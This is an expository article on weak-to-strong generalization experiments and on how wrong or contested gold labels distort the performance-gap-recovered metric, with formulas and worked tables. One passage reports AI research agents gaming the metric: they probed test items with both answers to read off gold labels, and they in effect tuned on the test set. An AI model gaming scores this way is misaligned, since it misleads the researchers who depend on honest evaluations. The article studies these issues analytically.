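# Noisy gold labels and the interpretation of performance gap recovered

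## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored, and where their gold labels come from

Weak-to-strong generalization is studied in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers have a small, less capable model label a set of examples, train a larger, more capable model on those labels, including the wrong ones, and then measure how much the larger model outperforms the small one. Many report the result as performance gap recovered (PGR), a ratio calculated from three test scores. Each score measures agreement with gold labels, which are reference answers that usually come from people. Some gold labels are wrong, and others belong to questions on which careful people still disagree, so a high or low PGR can partly reflect the labels rather than the models.

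### Why a small model stands in for people

Developers steer today's language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. This depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) worried about models whose output raters can no longer judge. Their example was a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no human could reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

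That situation is hard to study directly, partly because when people cannot judge answers, they also lack trustworthy ones to score against. Burns and colleagues therefore studied an analogous setup, using tasks for which people already have reference answers. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a much larger one takes the place of the AI system that is more capable than its supervisors. The analogy still motivates this research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for the much smarter systems that humans may one day have to oversee.

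The larger model will not necessarily do better than its teacher. It is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the errors, and a perfect copy of the teacher would gain nothing. Burns and colleagues hope for an improvement because of pretraining, the earlier phase in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. They think a strong pretrained model already has most of what the task requires, and the weak labels only have to bring it out. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, put a similar idea in Bayesian terms. The teacher's flawed rules of thumb predict the labels better than the real task does, so the training data favour those rules, but the student starts out with a stronger leaning towards the real task. Experiments have to determine which influence is stronger, and PGR is meant to measure this.

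### Three models and one ratio

A single run of the experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers split a labelled dataset and train a small model on one part, using the gold labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the other part. Its labels are usually "soft", meaning probabilities such as 0.8 for "yes" rather than flat verdicts.
3. A larger pretrained model trains on these weak labels alone and becomes the strong student.
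4. Another copy of the larger model trains on gold labels instead. This is the strong ceiling, and its score marks the top of the scale.
5. All three models answer a separate set of test items, and the researchers mark the answers against the gold labels.

PGR is then the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student has covered:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

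Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 10/20 = 0.5, or 50%. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to supervise a 14-billion-parameter model on school science questions. The supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, for a PGR of 46%.

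PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Using the same two models but a different dataset and training method, Lang and colleagues trained a student that scored 62.2% under a supervisor that scored 64.9%, a PGR of about −11%. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) list a PGR of 1537.5% for one of their models. A PGR that large comes from a tiny gap between supervisor and ceiling. EleutherAI left four datasets out of its results because all three models scored almost perfectly on them, so there was almost no gap to recover.

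Researchers also put different metrics into the formula, though the idea stays much the same. Burns and colleagues use accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" item above a random "no" item. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses expected errors, so the order of each subtraction is reversed.

The score depends on which baseline is at the bottom of the scale. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report a ratio called recovery, which is similar to PGR but starts from the untrained student rather than the weak teacher. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, their teacher averaged 52.6%. The largest student averaged 79.4% before any training, 86.0% after plain training on weak labels and 87.0% after training on gold labels. Its recovery is therefore 87%, but its PGR, which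 starts from the teacher's score, is 97%. Before any training, its PGR would already have been 78%. Much of a high PGR can therefore come from what the strong model could already do.

### The experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, released their study in December 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which AI developers have long since surpassed, so the numbers are dated. Later researchers still follow the study's design closely.

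The largest group of tasks came from 22 existing language datasets, on subjects from science and reading comprehension to sentiment and ethics. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into yes/no questions. For multiple-choice questions, they paired the question with one candidate answer at a time, and the model only had to say whether that answer was correct. They also balanced the two classes, so random guessing gets 50% on every dataset. The other tasks were chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best next move, and reward modelling, which used OpenAI's own data from the development of ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use it to train chatbots.

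The strong models spanned many orders of magnitude in computing power, and the student beat its supervisor in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, even very weak supervisors gave a PGR above 20%, and for the largest students plain training recovered about half of the gap or more in many cases. PGR varied more on chess, from near zero for the smallest supervisors to above 40% where supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

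The students still learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues could tell because student and supervisor agreed more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they share some errors. For the language tasks, they addressed this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student on a blend of the weak label and the student's own current guess, with the guess rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on the guess rose to three quarters. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR across these tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

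That jump is the study's best-known result, but it does not hold everywhere. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI, using an 8-billion-parameter student, found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that had a usable gap, but only weak evidence that the confidence loss helped. It did better on 16 of the 21, which was not statistically significant.

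Recent work uses PGR both to rank training methods, as Lang and colleagues do with seven of them, and as a target to optimise directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached in a week. Anthropic then tried the agents' most effective method on a production model and found no statistically significant improvement.

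### Where the gold labels enter

A gold label is the answer that an experiment treats as right, which may differ from the true answer, if the question has one. The gold error rate, written e, is the share of items on which the two differ. Burns and colleagues call their gold labels "ground truth", which amounts to assuming that e is zero, and in one side experiment they take the labels to be 100% accurate. This simplification was sensible for their purposes, because they wanted to study the supervisor's errors.

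The source of the gold labels varies by dataset. In the chess data, the gold label is the solution move stored with the puzzle. In the reward-modelling data, it is one labeller's choice between two replies. The language datasets use whatever labels their makers recorded, often from paid annotators. Some later researchers openly place less trust in gold labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that training on weak labels filtered by their method could match or beat training on gold labels. One reason they give is that the filtered labels are often the best ones where the "ground truth" is not.

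These labels do four jobs in a weak-to-strong experiment:

- They train the weak supervisor. In the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, half of each training set went to this.
- They train the strong ceiling.
- They decide what counts as a right answer when all three models take the test.
- In some experiments they also decide when to stop training.

A student often improves early in training and then gets worse as it begins to fit its supervisor's errors, so stopping at the right moment can improve the result. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that using gold labels to choose when to stop gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than using weak labels. They call using gold labels this way cheating, because nobody would have them in the situation the experiment imitates, and their main language results use weak labels for stopping.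 EleutherAI also uses weak labels to choose when to stop.

A looser form of the practice, in which researchers develop their methods while watching scores that depend on gold labels, is harder to avoid. Burns and colleagues did this too, though they held out the largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Wen and colleagues let their agents request PGR scores without limit, and admit that the test set in effect became part of the tuning.

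Some of those agents also found an exploit that shows how directly PGR depends on the gold labels. An agent would submit each of the two possible answers to one test item, keeping everything else the same, and see which submission got the higher PGR. This reveals the item's gold label but not necessarily the true answer, because where the annotator was wrong, the wrong answer raises the score.

The strong student is the only one of the three models trained without gold labels, though they still affect it indirectly because its supervisor was trained on them.

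### Four kinds of label noise

The term "label noise" covers several different problems. Frénay and Kaban's survey lists insufficient information, expert mistakes and encoding errors among the causes. When interpreting PGR, it helps to separate four kinds of noise, because a model can learn some but not others, and because in one kind it is unclear whether the label is wrong.

The simplest labelling error is a slip, as when an annotator judges a film review favourable but clicks "negative" by accident. Errors like this are random gold noise, because nothing in the review predicts them and so no model can learn them from the text.

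Gold noise is systematic when it comes from annotators' habitual mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". An annotator who cannot tell the two cats apart will make the same mistake repeatedly, and a model can learn the pattern. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that most of the noise in the datasets they examined was systematic.

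Sometimes an item has a correct label but does not contain enough information to determine it. One picture in their study shows a cropped fragment of an antique sewing machine, and another shows a male whose exact age nobody could work out. Reviewers upheld the existing label in both cases. A label based on thin evidence can still be right, but errors are more likely and harder to catch.

On a contested item, people have all the information they need and still disagree. Four of the 22 language datasets used in 2023 come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. In one of them, the model is given a request followed by an excuse and must classify the excuse as valid or invalid. Suppose a teenager, asked to help clear out the garage, answers that a friend has had a bad week and needs company. Some careful readers will accept that excuse and others will not, and rereading it won't resolve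 their disagreement. Such an item may have no true answer. If so, its gold error rate is undefined, because there is nothing for the gold label to differ from.

In practice, these kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart. When five reviewers split three to two, the record is the same whether they were judging a blurred photograph or a moral question.

### How often gold labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues' count of label errors in test data is probably the best known. Researchers had known for years about errors in training sets, but often assumed that test labels were correct. Checking millions of labels by hand would have cost too much, so the team first ran an algorithm that compares each label with a model's predictions and flags the suspicious ones. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets that had many errors, where they judged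 only a sample. The workers saw the existing label and the model's alternative, and said whether the item matched the first, the second, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five backed the existing label, the team counted it as an error. Averaged over the datasets, the workers' judgments confirmed about half of the flagged errors.

| Test set | Content | Estimated label errors | Share of confirmed errors for which most workers chose the alternative label |
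|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% | 33% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% | 27% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% | not given |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 1.54% | 48% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% | 24% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% | 41% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5.83% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% | 54% |
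| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% | 56% |

The average is 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues regard it as a lower bound because the crowd workers checked only the items that the algorithm had flagged. For ImageNet, they also had experts review 1,934 images, both flagged and unflagged, for over a minute each, compared with the crowd workers' five seconds. The experts found label errors in 16% of the unflagged images, which would put the error rate for the whole set closer to 20%.

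None of these figures is quite e, for the reasons shown in the last column of the table. In 552 of the 725 film reviews that count as errors, no option won a majority. Most workers agreed on the other label in only 173, or 0.7% of the whole test set. The higher estimate for ImageNet also needs care, because in more than half of the faults that the experts found in unflagged images, the existing label and another label both applied. That is a real defect in a test that accepts one answer per picture, but the existing label is not false. The value of e depends on which of these cases are counted, and for ImageNet it ranges from about 3% to about 20%.

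None of the ten datasets is among the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used, which also makes it harder to apply these numbers to weak-to-strong experiments. However, in one side experiment they had AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervise newer vision models on the ImageNet validation set, the same 50,000 photographs that Northcutt and colleagues checked. In one pairing the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 60.7% and the ceiling 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The whole gap between supervisor and ceiling is 7.1 points, and by the crowd workers' count alone, nearly 6% of the images have wrong or doubtful labels.

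## How errors in the test labels change the score

Wrong gold labels can affect both training and test scoring. The effect on scoring is easier to work out separately, so suppose that the weak supervisor, strong student and strong ceiling are already trained and only the test labels contain errors. Each model then has a true accuracy, which is the share of test items it answers correctly, and a measured accuracy, which is the share on which its answer matches the gold label. Researchers want PGR to reflect true accuracy, but they can only calculate it from measured accuracy.

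### What a perfect model scores

A model that always gives the true answer is marked wrong wherever the gold label is wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore 1 − e, where e is the fraction of gold labels that are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%.

Whether a model can outscore one that always gives the true answer depends on the kind of label error. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that no model can, except by luck on a finite test, if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class and the right label remains the most common one within each class. Nothing else about an item then helps predict whether its label is wrong, so the true answer is always the best guess at the label.

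The first condition fails when annotators make the same kind of mistake regularly. Suppose they often mistake sarcastic film reviews for praise. A model that has learned this habit will label those reviews positive and be scored as correct. If all the gold errors follow habits like this, a model that imitates the annotators perfectly scores 100%, although its true accuracy is only 1 − e. A model that imitates them only partly can also outscore a model that is always right. With 10% of labels wrong, a model that is right on 98% of the correctly labelled items and repeats half of the wrong labels scores 93.2%, while the model that is always right scores 90%.

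Some dataset builders treat a score above 1 − e as a warning sign. *TamilEOT* (2026) introduces a dataset for detecting, from telephone speech in Tamil, whether a speaker has finished their turn. It estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct, and notes that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with labeller error. The estimate is rough because it comes from 197 clips checked by one listener, who got three of them wrong. The best model scored 86.13%, well below 97.1%. However, a model that scores below 1 − e may still have learned the annotators' habits, since it can repeat their mistakes and add many of its own.

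### Measured accuracy on yes/no tasks

On a yes/no task, if the gold label is wrong, the other answer is right. On a wrongly labelled item, a model therefore either gives the true answer and is marked wrong, which is a correction, or repeats the error and is marked right. The correction rate q is the share of wrongly labelled items that the model corrects.

To get from true to measured accuracy, subtract the corrections, which are right answers marked wrong. They make up e × q of all items. Then add the repeated errors, which are wrong answers marked right and make up e × (1 − q) of all items:

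measured accuracy = true accuracy − eq + e(1 − q) = true accuracy + e(1 − 2q)

If a model gives the right answer on exactly half of the mislabeled examples, the two effects cancel and its score equals its true accuracy, however many labels are wrong. The score understates its accuracy if it gets more than half of them right and overstates it if it gets fewer right. The difference is never larger than e, the fraction of labels that are wrong.

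*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives an example of such cancelling on a task with many classes. Guo used careful human relabelling to rescore models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs selected because an earlier model had failed on them. The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but the new labels turned 26% of its errors into right answers (about 9% of the images) and 13% of its right answers into errors (about 8%). A small change in score after relabelling therefore doesn't show that few labels were wrong.

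### Why random errors leave PGR unchanged

If the gold noise is random, the wrongly labelled items are a random sample of the test, and a model should do as well on them as on the rest. Its correction rate q equals its true accuracy. Putting this into the formula gives a straight line:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

With random errors in 10% of the test labels, a model with a true accuracy of 70% scores 66%, one with 88% scores 80.4%, and a perfect one scores 90%. A model that guesses at random still scores 50%. The errors move the other scores towards 50%, with larger drops for more accurate models.

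There is fairly little published work on this problem. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, lists only four earlier works on testing classifiers against noisy labels, and many more on training with them. One of the four, Lam and Stork's *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (2003), relates a classifier's apparent error rate to its true one, assuming that labelling errors occur at a known rate and are independent of the classifier's errors. When the labeller and classifier are not independent, Lam and Stork could derive only upper and lower bounds.

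The same straight line appears when a language model marks another model's answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe such a judge by the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. The slope is the first share minus the second. Gold labels with random errors act like a judge that accepts 1 − e of the right answers and e of the wrong ones, so the slope is 1 − 2e. Choi and colleagues treat estimating a model's accuracy from such a judge as a version of an older statistical problem, estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

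All three models in a weak-to-strong experiment lie on the same line. Write w, s and c for the true accuracies of the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling. When one score is subtracted from another, the constant e disappears, and the factor 1 − 2e then cancels:

measured PGR = (1 − 2e)(s − w) / (1 − 2e)(c − w) = (s − w) / (c − w)

Random noise in the test labels leaves PGR unchanged, apart from sampling error, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

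Other common comparisons are less robust to label errors than PGR. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, by Cormack and Kołcz, discusses email labels that contain more errors than the best spam filters make. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong at random, and one filter makes mistakes on 1% of emails and another on 2%. Their measured error rates are 3.94% and 4.88%, so the second filter looks only about a quarter worse even though it makes twice as many mistakes. PGR avoids this problem because it is a ratio of differences, and the constant that distorts the error rates cancels when they are subtracted.

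### Several classes and unequal error rates

PGR is also unchanged on a task with K possible answers, if wrong labels fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong answers. A model gets the mark when the label and its answer are both right. When both are wrong, they match only once in K − 1 cases, whichever wrong answers the model tends to give. This again produces a straight line:

measured accuracy = e/(K − 1) + [1 − eK/(K − 1)] × true accuracy

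With four answer choices and random errors in 10% of the test labels, measured accuracy is 0.033 + 0.867 × true accuracy. The same formula applies to all three models, so its constants cancel in PGR as before. With two answer choices, it reduces to the earlier formula.

It can fail when annotators mislabel one class more often than another. Take a yes/no test on which the true answer is "yes" for half of the items. Annotators wrongly mark a fifth of those items "no" and make no other mistakes, so the overall error rate e is again 10%. Judged by the true answers, the supervisor is right on 70% of each class and the ceiling on 88% of each. Judged by the annotators' labels, they score 66% and 80.4%.

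Two students with the same true accuracy of 80%, and so the same true PGR of 0.56, can have different measured PGRs. One is right on 70% of the true "yes" items and 90% of the true "no" items. It scores 76%, for a measured PGR of 0.69. The other is right on 90% of the true "yes" items and 70% of the true "no" items. It scores 72%, for a measured PGR of 0.42, because many correct "yes" answers are marked wrong. The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers noise of this kind, but it guarantees only that a perfect model gets the highest score. PGR depends on the distances between imperfect models, which the noise can still change.

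Unequal error rates are likely in the 2023 language tasks, because Burns and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into yes/no items. Suppose the answer key for a four-option question is wrong and another option is right. The item that pairs the question with the keyed answer then has a false "yes" label, but only one of the three possible items that use another option has a false "no" label. If half of the items use the keyed answer and half use another option chosen at random, false "yes" labels will be three times as common as false "no" labels.

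Balancing the classes, as Burns and colleagues roughly did, largely prevents label errors from giving one class more weight in the score than the other. The weight on a model's accuracy on true "yes" items is the number of those items labelled "yes" minus the number labelled "no". For true "no" items, it is the number labelled "no" minus the number labelled "yes". The two weights are equal when the test contains as many "yes" labels as "no" labels. The score then depends on the plain average of the model's accuracies on the two classes, and PGR is right if accuracy means that average.

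PGR computed from ROC AUC, EleutherAI's ranking metric, is similarly protected from random label errors, even when the classes are unbalanced. When labels are wrong, some pairs of a "yes" and a "no" item contain two items that really belong to the same class, so their ranking is random, and a few pairs have their true order reversed. If the errors are random within each class, the proportions of these pairs are the same for every model. Measured AUC is then a straight-line function of true AUC, and PGR is unchanged.

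### What random errors cost

Random label errors make PGR harder to measure, even when they leave it unchanged on average. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 18 points between supervisor and ceiling shrinks to 14.4 points, while the scatter from testing on a limited number of items stays about the same.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, show how wrong labels affect a comparison of two yes/no classifiers. On each item, the better classifier gains a point on the worse one, loses a point or ties. The two tie whenever they give the same answer, whatever the label, so a wrong label can only turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. If the labelling errors are independent of the models' errors, the average gap is multiplied by exactly 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong, while the number of items that contribute to the gap stays the same. The number of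 items needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the test set has to be roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as large.

| Random gold errors | Share of each true gap that remains | Test items needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 1.13 times |
| 5% | 90% | 1.23 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.56 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.78 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.25 times |

At the error rates usually reported for test sets, the number of extra items needed is modest. Estimating a single model's true accuracy takes more, because scores closer to 50% also vary more from one test set to another. Under Choi and colleagues' variance formula, estimating the accuracy of a model that is truly 88% accurate takes about 2.3 times as many items when 10% of the labels are wrong, even if the error rate is known exactly. Lam and Stork calculated how many noisy test items give as much information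 as one perfectly labelled item, and found the number surprisingly low at realistic error rates.

Dorner and Hardt prove that, for comparing two models, it is better to label more items once each than to label fewer items several times and take the majority answer. Suppose there is money for 3,000 labels, and each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Using three labels per item lowers the error rate to 2.8% but covers only 1,000 items, which are as informative as about 890 perfectly labelled ones. Labelling 3,000 items once each is as informative as having 1,920 perfectly labelled items. The proof applies to large enough budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion settings gave the same result for smaller ones. The proof also assumes that extra unlabelled items cost little and that the errors do not favour the worse model.

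Label error rates can also rise when researchers look for harder tests. Weak-to-strong experiments need items on which supervisor and ceiling differ, and a natural way to find them is to keep the items that existing models get wrong. Guo tried this on ImageNet's validation images, 11.1% of which have a wrong label according to the relabelling. Among the images that a single standard classifier got wrong, 28% had a wrong label. A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because its label is wrong, so this filter collects both kinds.

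### When the models treat wrong labels differently

If the gold errors follow a pattern, a model's correction rate no longer has to equal its accuracy. Each of the three models can have its own, written q_w, q_s and q_c for supervisor, student and ceiling. Applying the yes/no formula to each score and subtracting gives the general result:

measured PGR = [s − w − 2e(q_s − q_w)] / [c − w − 2e(q_c − q_w)]

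The distortion comes from the two terms containing e. If the student corrects more wrong labels than the supervisor does, the numerator shrinks. If the ceiling corrects fewer than the supervisor does, the denominator grows. Either change lowers measured PGR.

If all three models have the same correction rate, both terms are zero and PGR is exact. Under random noise the correction rates differ, but PGR is still exact because the differences are proportional to the differences in accuracy. PGR is distorted when a model corrects more or fewer wrong labels than this proportion implies.

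For a worked example, let 10% of the gold labels be wrong. The weak supervisor has a true accuracy of 0.70 and corrects half of the wrong labels. The strong ceiling has a true accuracy of 0.88 and corrects 40% of them, a low rate for such an accurate model, but a plausible one if training on similar labels has taught it some of the annotators' habits. Two possible students are tested against them:

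| Model | True accuracy | Correction rate | Measured accuracy | True PGR | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.70 | | |
| Strong ceiling | 0.88 | 0.4 | 0.90 | | |
| Student A | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Student B | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Student A is the better model, but its measured PGR is much lower. A researcher who used PGR to choose between the two training methods would pick the one that produced student B.

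Wrong labels can give the less accurate student the higher score. For example, a test might have 1,000 items, 100 of them wrongly labelled. Student A gives the true answer on 760 of the 900 correctly labelled items and on 90 of the other 100, so it is right 850 times. It scores 770, because it gets marks for the 760 and for the 10 wrong labels it repeats. Student B is right on 780 of the 900 and on 20 of the 100, or 800 in all, but it scores 860 because it repeats 80 wrong labels. Of B's 90-mark lead, 20 marks come from correctly labelled items and 70 from repeating more of the wrong labels.

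If the errors were random instead, a supervisor, student A and ceiling with the same accuracies would score 0.66, 0.78 and 0.804. PGR would be 0.12/0.144 = 0.83, the true value. The ceiling's score is lower than in the table, but this doesn't change PGR, because all three scores are the same linear function of true accuracy.

A perfect model would score 1 − e = 0.90, the same as the ceiling in the table. A student that made no mistakes would therefore have a measured PGR of exactly 1, although its true PGR would be 0.30/0.18, or 1.67.

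Knowing the gold error rate is not enough to correct for label errors. If a researcher assumes random noise and converts all three scores into estimates of true accuracy by reversing the straight line, PGR stays the same, for the same reason that random noise leaves it unchanged. The estimates can also be badly wrong. Student B's score of 0.86 would become an estimated accuracy of 0.95, when its true accuracy is 0.80. A proper correction requires the correction rates, which cannot be calculated from the three scores alone.

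The distortion is largest when the supervisor's and ceiling's measured accuracies are close. In the example, the measured gap is 20 points. If the student's true accuracy is held fixed, each rise of 10 percentage points in its correction rate lowers measured PGR by 0.10. With a measured gap of 5 points, the same rise would lower PGR by 0.40.

Small gaps also occur in real experiments, such as the 7.1-point gap on ImageNet with AlexNet as supervisor. Suppose the student's agreement with the gold labels had been 10 percentage points lower on the nearly 6% of images with wrong or doubtful labels, and the same on the rest. Its score would have dropped by about 0.6 points and its PGR by about 8 points, from 58% to 50%. The drop would be the same whether the answers that no longer matched the gold labels were right or wrong.

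Patterned errors can reverse the order of two models. Dorner and Hardt analyse this by looking only at items on which one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose only the better model is right on 12% of items and only the worse model is right on 8%, for a true gap of 4 points. If the labels are right on 70% of the first group and 95% of the second, the better model scores 2.4 points below the worse one. In an experiment, this could make the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling negative, or make a student that has improved on its supervisor look worse than the supervisor. In this case, a larger test set makes the wrong order more certain.

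### Evidence that models differ in this way

Wrong labels in real benchmarks often follow patterns that could affect models unequally. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a hand inspection of suspicious items, which found that the most common cause of bad labels was the way the benchmark had been built. In RM-Bench, a test for reward models, some items pair a short reply, labelled as the better one, with a detailed reply that contains an inserted flaw. Sometimes the short reply is so terse that the flawed one is still better. A model that tends to choose detailed replies would pick the better reply in many of these mislabelled pairs, while one that tends to choose short replies would do so in few, even if the two models were equally good overall.

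Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs for which most crowd workers had agreed on a different label from the original. NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. So a model's accuracy on the original labels can be a very poor guide to how often it gives the right label when the original is wrong.

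Over the whole test, however, correcting the labels left the ranking of the models largely unchanged, because these photographs made up only 2.9% of the items that Northcutt and colleagues scored. When they raised that share by removing correctly labelled photographs, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 at about 9%. A stable ranking offers only limited reassurance about PGR, since the gaps between models' scores can change considerably before any two models swap places.

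The reversal may also be somewhat exaggerated. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to find the suspicious photographs, so the set consists of cases in which the model's prediction differed from the original label and crowd workers preferred the prediction. This favours ResNet-50, and probably ResNet-18 as well, when the models are scored on the corrected labels. All 34 models had also trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they correspond to the strong ceiling rather than the student.

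## What the strong ceiling learns from noisy training labels

The strong ceiling is both trained and tested on gold labels, so wrong labels can change the model at the top of the scale as well as its score. Despite its name, the ceiling is just a model from one training run, and another model can beat it.

### How the training run sets the ceiling

Burns and colleagues treat the ceiling's score as roughly what the strong model can do when it applies its full capabilities to a task. Their results show how much that score depends on the training method. On a subset of their language tasks, fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels gave an average accuracy of 82%. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations without changing the model, reached only 72% when trained on gold labels. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels first and then fitting the probe on gold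 labels gave 78%. If the plain probe had been the ceiling, this mixed method would have beaten it by 6 points.

Researchers who improve the student's training should consider whether to improve the ceiling's training in the same way. In their work on reward models, Burns and colleagues gave the student an extra round of training on chat text, without the human ratings. The extra round also helped models trained on gold labels, so comparing the improved student with the old ceiling would have exaggerated the gain. Burns and colleagues retrained the ceiling in the same way, and PGR still rose by about 10–20%.

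Changing the strong model also changes the ceiling. In the ImageNet experiment, a second student built on a larger vision model scored 64.2%, 3.5 points more than the first student, but its PGR was 42%, compared with 58% for the first. The larger model's ceiling was 74.9%, 11.2 points higher than the first model's.

### Random errors mostly average out

If annotators sometimes click the wrong button, a model can still learn the right rule, because most of the labels on similar items are right. Suppose a model in effect takes a majority vote among similar training items, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. With five similar items the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time, and with nine it is wrong 0.09% of the time. Real training is less tidy, but random errors still lower the ceiling's true accuracy by less as the training set grows.

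Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on SciQ, a set of school science questions. They flipped gold labels at random until 58% to 85% were right, then trained students on about 13,000 of these labels. The students were substantially more accurate than the labels. The errors were in the student's labels, but the same result applies to a ceiling trained on gold labels with random errors.

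### Systematic errors stay in the model

More data does not help if annotators make the same mistake on all similar items. The majority label is then wrong too, and the model learns the mistake more thoroughly from a larger training set.

In a companion experiment, Burns and colleagues used labels that were as accurate as the randomly flipped ones but had errors the student could easily copy. The labels came from supervisors given only some of the student's features. This time the students hardly improved on their supervisors. In a more extreme test on other language tasks, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every question, which made copying trivial. Average PGR with plain training fell from about 20% to almost zero.

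A ceiling may learn human errors more easily than a student learns a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. However, they expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, especially if those models learn from human text. A strong model may therefore already have learned the misconception behind a wrong human label, and training on such labels would make it more likely to give the wrong answer. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it with real annotators' mistakes.

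In an invented example, annotators mislabel 10% of the items in both the training and the test set, making the same kinds of mistakes in each. One ceiling trains on these original labels and another on corrected labels. Both are right on 92% of the correctly labelled test items, but the first has learned to repeat most of the annotators' mistakes and gives the true answer on only 20% of the mislabelled ones.

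| Model | Right on correctly labelled items | Right on wrongly labelled items | True accuracy | Score on original test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 72% | 50% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Strong student | 85% | 70% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Ceiling trained on original labels | 92% | 20% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Ceiling trained on corrected labels | 92% | 92% | 92.0% | 83.6% |

Learning the annotators' habits lowers the ceiling's true accuracy by 7.2 points and raises its measured score by the same amount. A researcher who saw only the last column would think the corrected labels had made the model worse.

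The weak supervisor also trains on gold labels, so it can learn the same habits and pass some of them on to the student. How much each model picks up has to be measured, and the percentages in the table are only assumptions.

### What a PGR above 1 can mean

A student can outscore its ceiling for several reasons. The student may have scored higher by chance on the test questions. The ceiling may have been trained badly, with too little data or unsuitable settings. The student's training method may be better, and the ceiling might also improve with that method. Or the student may have avoided errors that the ceiling learned from the annotators' labels.

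Avoiding annotators' errors raises PGR only if the test labels contain fewer of those errors than the training labels. Suppose the student in the table gave the true answer on 90% of the wrongly labelled items instead of 70%. Its true accuracy would be 85.5%, higher than that of the ceiling trained on the original labels. Its PGR would be 1.05 on corrected test labels but 0.37 on the original ones.

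*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports several PGRs above 100% on mathematics problems. The supervisors were small chat models with no further training. Each supervisor wrote ten worked solutions to every question, and the researchers kept a question only if enough of the ten reached the same final answer. They trained the strong model on the remaining questions. They then had that model answer the discarded questions ten times each, and added its more consistent solutions to the training set for a fresh copy of the strong model.

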